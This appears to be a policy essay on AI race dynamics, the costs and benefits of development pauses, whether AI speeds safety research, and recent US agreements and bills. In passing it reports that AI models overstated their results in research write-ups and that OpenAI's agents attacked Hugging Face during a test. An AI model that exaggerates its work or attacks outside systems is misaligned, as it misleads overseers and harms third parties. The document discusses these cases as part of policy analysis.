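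A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d and takes care s. The follower can win by taking slightly less care than s − d, which is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower will accept defeat only if

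s − d ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ d/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leading team can maintain a care level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead, it can maintain a care level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, and it can be perfectly safe if enmity is 0.2 or less. But two equally skilled teams with any enmity will cut their care to zero.

Large leads and friendly rivals make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make it more dangerous, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that danger increases when teams know more about each other's abilities. One reason is that teams have the most to gain from skimping on safety when they know they are evenly matched.

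Even after rivals agree to slow down, secrecy can undermine the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose internal AI is ahead of what the public can see. In this model, the longer a company can hide a new capability, the larger the lead it can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would each stop if their rivals did. But if they can't monitor one another well, each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

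Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simulated race in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster but built up risk for the player who chose it. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. AI companies might be even less careful than these players, because other people would bear most of the harm from an AI disaster. But companies also have lawyers, regulators and reputations to worry about.

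### One careful company or a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much more a rule for every company could achieve than one company's restraint. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering work in AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The company that reaches this second kind of AI earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

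| What the companies do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One almost stops capability research and the others respond | Differs by company | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

When one company holds back, its rivals slow down only slightly, so holding back alone achieves just over a quarter of what the unlimited rule would. Gan chose that rule to maximise the companies' combined profits, without counting harm to anyone else. So even selfish companies could want a law that slowed all of them, although each would want to speed up if the others slowed down voluntarily.

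The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is only 25%, the unlimited rule still reduces it to about 4%. Gan also assumes that a year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger of every later model by almost two thirds. Without any safety progress, Gan finds no reason to slow down, even under a common rule. The reason, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), is that a pause avoids the danger of training stronger models, but only safety research makes existing models less dangerous.

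### How a pause could backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The most serious involve where the work goes, how much computing power builds up, who enforces the pause and whether it ever ends.

If one country stops AI research, the work could move to countries that care less about safety, or continue in secret. A pause that exempts national security could push the work into the military, where it would be less open and more focused on weapons. The best response to these risks is a pause that covers every major developer, including armed forces, with checks that they comply. Bostrom accepts that an international agreement with effective verification might avoid some of these dangers. Verification is possible because large data centres and advanced chips are hard to hide, though governments may be reluctant to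 let foreign inspectors into military sites.

Computing power and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so developers might make a sudden leap when it ended. Society would then have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting new chips, or by gradually raising the permitted amount of training after the pause.

Extra computing power can also go into safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that computing power quadruples in a year. A company that started a year late could then follow its original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. This works only if somebody prevents the company from using all its computing power to catch up.

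Enforcing a pause could itself become dangerous. Bostrom worries that governments would build a powerful apparatus to do it and that the world would become more totalitarian. But inspectors can watch chip factories and large data centres without watching ordinary people. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected civil nuclear sites for decades without gaining power over the countries it visits. During a long pause, however, dangerous AI could eventually become able to run on a home computer, and enforcing the pause might then mean monitoring everyone's computers.

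A temporary pause could also become permanent. Whenever the end date approached, officials might find a reason to wait a little longer. Bostrom adds that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have a personal reason to postpone the launch. The worry is reasonable, since the United States kept its ban on supersonic flight over land for more than 50 years. The best protection is a law that expires unless legislators vote to renew it, and that ends the pause early if AI systems pass published safety tests. A permanent pause is less of a concern to people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who think building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone.

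If governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would be more useful. But the late pause that Bostrom prefers requires someone to recognise the right moment and then stop, which is difficult during an AI race.

Bostrom worries least about a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, and Gan's model suggests that one company's restraint achieves little. The pauses that could improve safety the most are therefore also the most likely to have serious side effects.

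### Is safety research speeding up too?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used Anthropic's internal data to measure how fast the company's models are improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers speed up.

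Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI can come up with new research ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had been exposed to the method.

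These findings are compatible because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments, even if people still supply the best ideas. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This ratio measures effort rather than discoveries. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed help from a person, and researchers rarely asked agents to do high-level planning.

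Whether safety research speeds up equally depends on the kind of work it requires. Agents can write tests, search for ways around a filter and label examples of bad behaviour, and people can check much of this quickly. It is much harder to check whether a model that behaves well would keep doing so when nobody could correct it. In Epoch AI's test, the models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Such exaggeration is a greater risk in safety research, where it could lead a company to release a dangerous system, than in work on training methods, where it wastes money.

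The length of the pause needed for control depends on how much AI speeds up control research relative to capability research. Suppose that without AI's help, developers would build a dangerous system in 24 months, and researchers would need 36 months to learn how to control it. A 12-month pause in development would then give researchers enough time. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of work, they would take 12 and 18 months, and a 6-month pause would be enough. If it doubled only the speed of capability research, the pause would have to last 24 months.

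No published figure shows which case is closer to the truth. Gan notes that Amodei thinks researchers with access to current models can make much faster progress on safety than they could before, and the improvement in safety filters supports this view. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a decline in monitoring, which is evidence against it. Kahn reports that OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to self-improving AI that stays aligned.

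Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be to keep both of two popular promises, which are to hold the risk of losing control near 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development can take up to 30 months, so it might be possible to keep both promises. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both.

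Nobody has measured that productivity, as Gan acknowledges. Companies could record how much computing power and staff time each safety improvement took, and have outsiders test whether it still works on the next, more capable model. A pause would help much more if the improvements carry over than if researchers have to start again with each generation. Without such evidence, governments can't know whether a year would be far too short or longer than necessary.

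### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

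On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term, so the consequences of failing an audit will matter more than the standards.

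The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it could improve control without delaying development. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the companies also put more into capability research. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort reduces the chance to about 4%. The model probably exaggerates the race, because it leaves out the income companies would lose by neglecting their customers.

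Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
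| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the warning signs earlier. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Gan's common rule, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If AI keeps improving at the doubled pace METR measured, it will progress as much in those 18 months as it previously did in three years.

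American law also can't slow developers in China. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's first model, a common rule limited to 12 months of delay achieves only about 40% of what the unlimited rule does. A longer slowdown would therefore need an agreement with China. Bostrom suggests a modest version: both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Inspectors could check that much more easily than whether a company's AI is aligned.
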